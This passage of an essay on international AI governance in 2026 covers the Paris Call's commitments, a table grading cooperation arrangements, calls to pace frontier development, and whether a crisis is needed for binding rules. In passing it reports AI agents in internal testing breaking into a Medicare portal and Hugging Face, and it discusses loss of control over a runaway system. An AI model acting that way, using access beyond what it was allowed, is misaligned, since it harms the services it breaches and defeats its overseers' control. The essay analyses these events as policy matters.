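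The texts also differ by one word, "verification", which matters for enforcement. In the Dutch copy and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian copy doesn't mention verification in that sentence, perhaps because it reproduces an earlier draft.

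The developers promise to create ways to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". Covering those stages is the most useful detail in the declaration, because many rules for AI products don't apply then, and OpenAI's agents were in internal use or testing when they broke into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face. The developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A developer could use that condition to refuse an evaluation it disliked.

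The promises about common rules are more cautious. All the signatories commit to setting up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format. But national authorities still establish or recognise the safety standards that developers have to meet. If France required a test for cyberattack skills and Canada didn't, both would be keeping their commitments. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that countries could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

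The signatories commit in general terms to share information and give early warning about incidents. They also recognise the value of stronger reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so they haven't yet decided that they need such a mechanism. Governments also accept that their laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. That would help the victims Tran writes about if it led to new laws, but the declaration doesn't specify what those laws should contain.

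Libnanews reports that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. A company that ignored its promises would risk only its reputation, and only if the breach were discovered. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the call has no means of enforcement. That criticism is fair, although a penalty clause might have driven away several signatories.

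The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants AI to be a leading subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, so it could discuss commitments that the Paris signatories can't deliver alone. Its leaders next meet in Miami in mid-December 2026, when Trump and Xi should meet for the fourth time that year. AsiaOne describes unfinished business on tariffs for their meeting.

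### How far each arrangement goes

The table grades the main arrangements by the four levels of coordination: information exchange, common minimum rules, an agreed pace and a joint development programme.

| Arrangement | Members | Level | Legally binding? | How members check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Information exchange | No | No checks |
| Council of Europe convention | Parties that ratify it | Minimum rules on human rights | Yes, once in force | National oversight and reports to other members |
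| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 193 countries | Information exchange | No | No checks |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | Information exchange at most so far | Founding agreement, few clear duties | No known checks |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | Outside the scale, as it covers supplies | No | Planned pilot to track shipments |
| US-China incident channel | 2 countries | Information exchange | No | Each relies on the other's reports |
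| Shenzhen understanding | 2 countries | One minimum rule for military AI | No | No known checks |
| Paris Call | 9 governments and 9 companies on the Dutch list | Information exchange, with plans for minimum rules | No | Independent evaluation in some cases |

Agreements that include both the United States and China contain very few commitments that either country could be shown to have broken. The Council of Europe convention and the Paris Call are more detailed, but China has joined neither, and the United States has signed only the convention. The countries that signed the Paris Call produce only a small share of the world's advanced AI, according to Stanford's count of notable models.

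None of the arrangements sets a pace or creates a joint development programme. People have discussed a shared laboratory for years, often calling it a "CERN for AI" after the European physics centre. *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024) includes an essay on what such an organisation might do. On 2 December 2026, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026) announced a public-private initiative to advance European research in "sovereign" AI. The word suggests that one aim is to depend less on foreign suppliers. Europeans may gain from that, but a successful programme could also add another competitor at the frontier of AI.

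### Calls to slow down

Some of the people who build frontier AI have asked for more than governments have agreed to. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

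Companies can give evaluators access without a treaty. Coordinating their pace is harder, because rivals that agree to delay products may break competition law unless a government gives them permission. An American agreement would also leave out Chinese developers, so global cooperation would require the Chinese government to take part. Amodei's essay can be sincere even though his company is itself racing, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side can want everyone to slow down while refusing to do it alone. But a leading company may also like an agreement that keeps its rivals behind, so governments shouldn't let the companies write the terms.

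Trump rejected calls for AI guardrails within days, Axios reported. On 29 September, he and six technology companies instead signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord may improve safety inside those companies, but it does not limit the pace of AI development. The agreement Trump and Xi had reached a few days earlier covered how to handle incidents and also included no commitment to slow down.

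### Does it take a crisis?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that lasting international rules for AI may come only after a crisis. According to the paper, the United States sees no reason to restrict its companies through a treaty, and China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models. International institutions are weak, and AI companies know far more than the officials who would regulate them. A crisis could change this by making it more damaging for politicians to do nothing than to cooperate.

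International cooperation has followed crises before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The G20's leaders first met in 2008 because of the financial crisis, which is one of the paper's case studies. But the Council of Europe wrote a binding AI convention without a disaster, and more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum tax for multinational companies without one. Crises may be necessary for agreements that require powerful countries to give up a lot, and much less necessary for other agreements.

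The events of 2026 are only a weak test of the argument. One kind of crisis that Wilkinson and colleagues imagine is a failure that shows people had less control over AI than they thought. The breaches at Medicare and Hugging Face did that on a small scale. Afterwards the United States and China announced their incident channel, and the Paris signatories wrote a promise about shutting down models during internal use, but the timing alone doesn't show that the breaches caused either.

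The dates make it doubtful that the incidents started the talks. Trump and Xi agreed to hold an AI dialogue in May, before the Medicare breach on 18 June. According to ABC Color, the Paris meeting continued discussions that leaders and companies had begun at the G7 summit on 17 June. That was one day before the breach and over three months before Australians heard about it. The incidents probably influenced what governments discussed, especially the reporting of accidents, but they haven't led to a binding international agreement.

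This result fits the crisis argument, since the damage was small and governments accepted only small obligations. But it also fits the view that no crisis will be enough. The argument is hard to disprove as long as its supporters can say after each incident that it wasn't serious enough. They could make it testable by making a specific prediction, for example that if an AI accident shut down hospitals in several countries, the United States and China would accept binding safety tests within two years.

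A crisis wouldn't automatically produce restraint either. In the worked example of two states racing, raising the harm from a catastrophe (*C*) from 2 to 10 cut the trust a state needed in its rival from 91% to 22%. Suppose each government is 50% sure that the other will hold back. If a frightening accident raised *C* that much without changing trust, both would hold back. But if each suspected that the accident was an attack by the other, trust might fall to 20%, and both would keep racing.

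Preparation before a crisis therefore matters a great deal, and Wilkinson and colleagues devote a chapter to it. A working incident channel could help a government explain to a rival, before the rival decides how to respond, that a runaway system was not a deliberate attack. Draft rules and trained inspectors would also let governments act while the public is still paying attention. Waiting for a crisis without preparing would be a poor plan, because the first serious loss of control over a very capable system might leave governments no chance to apply what they learned from it.
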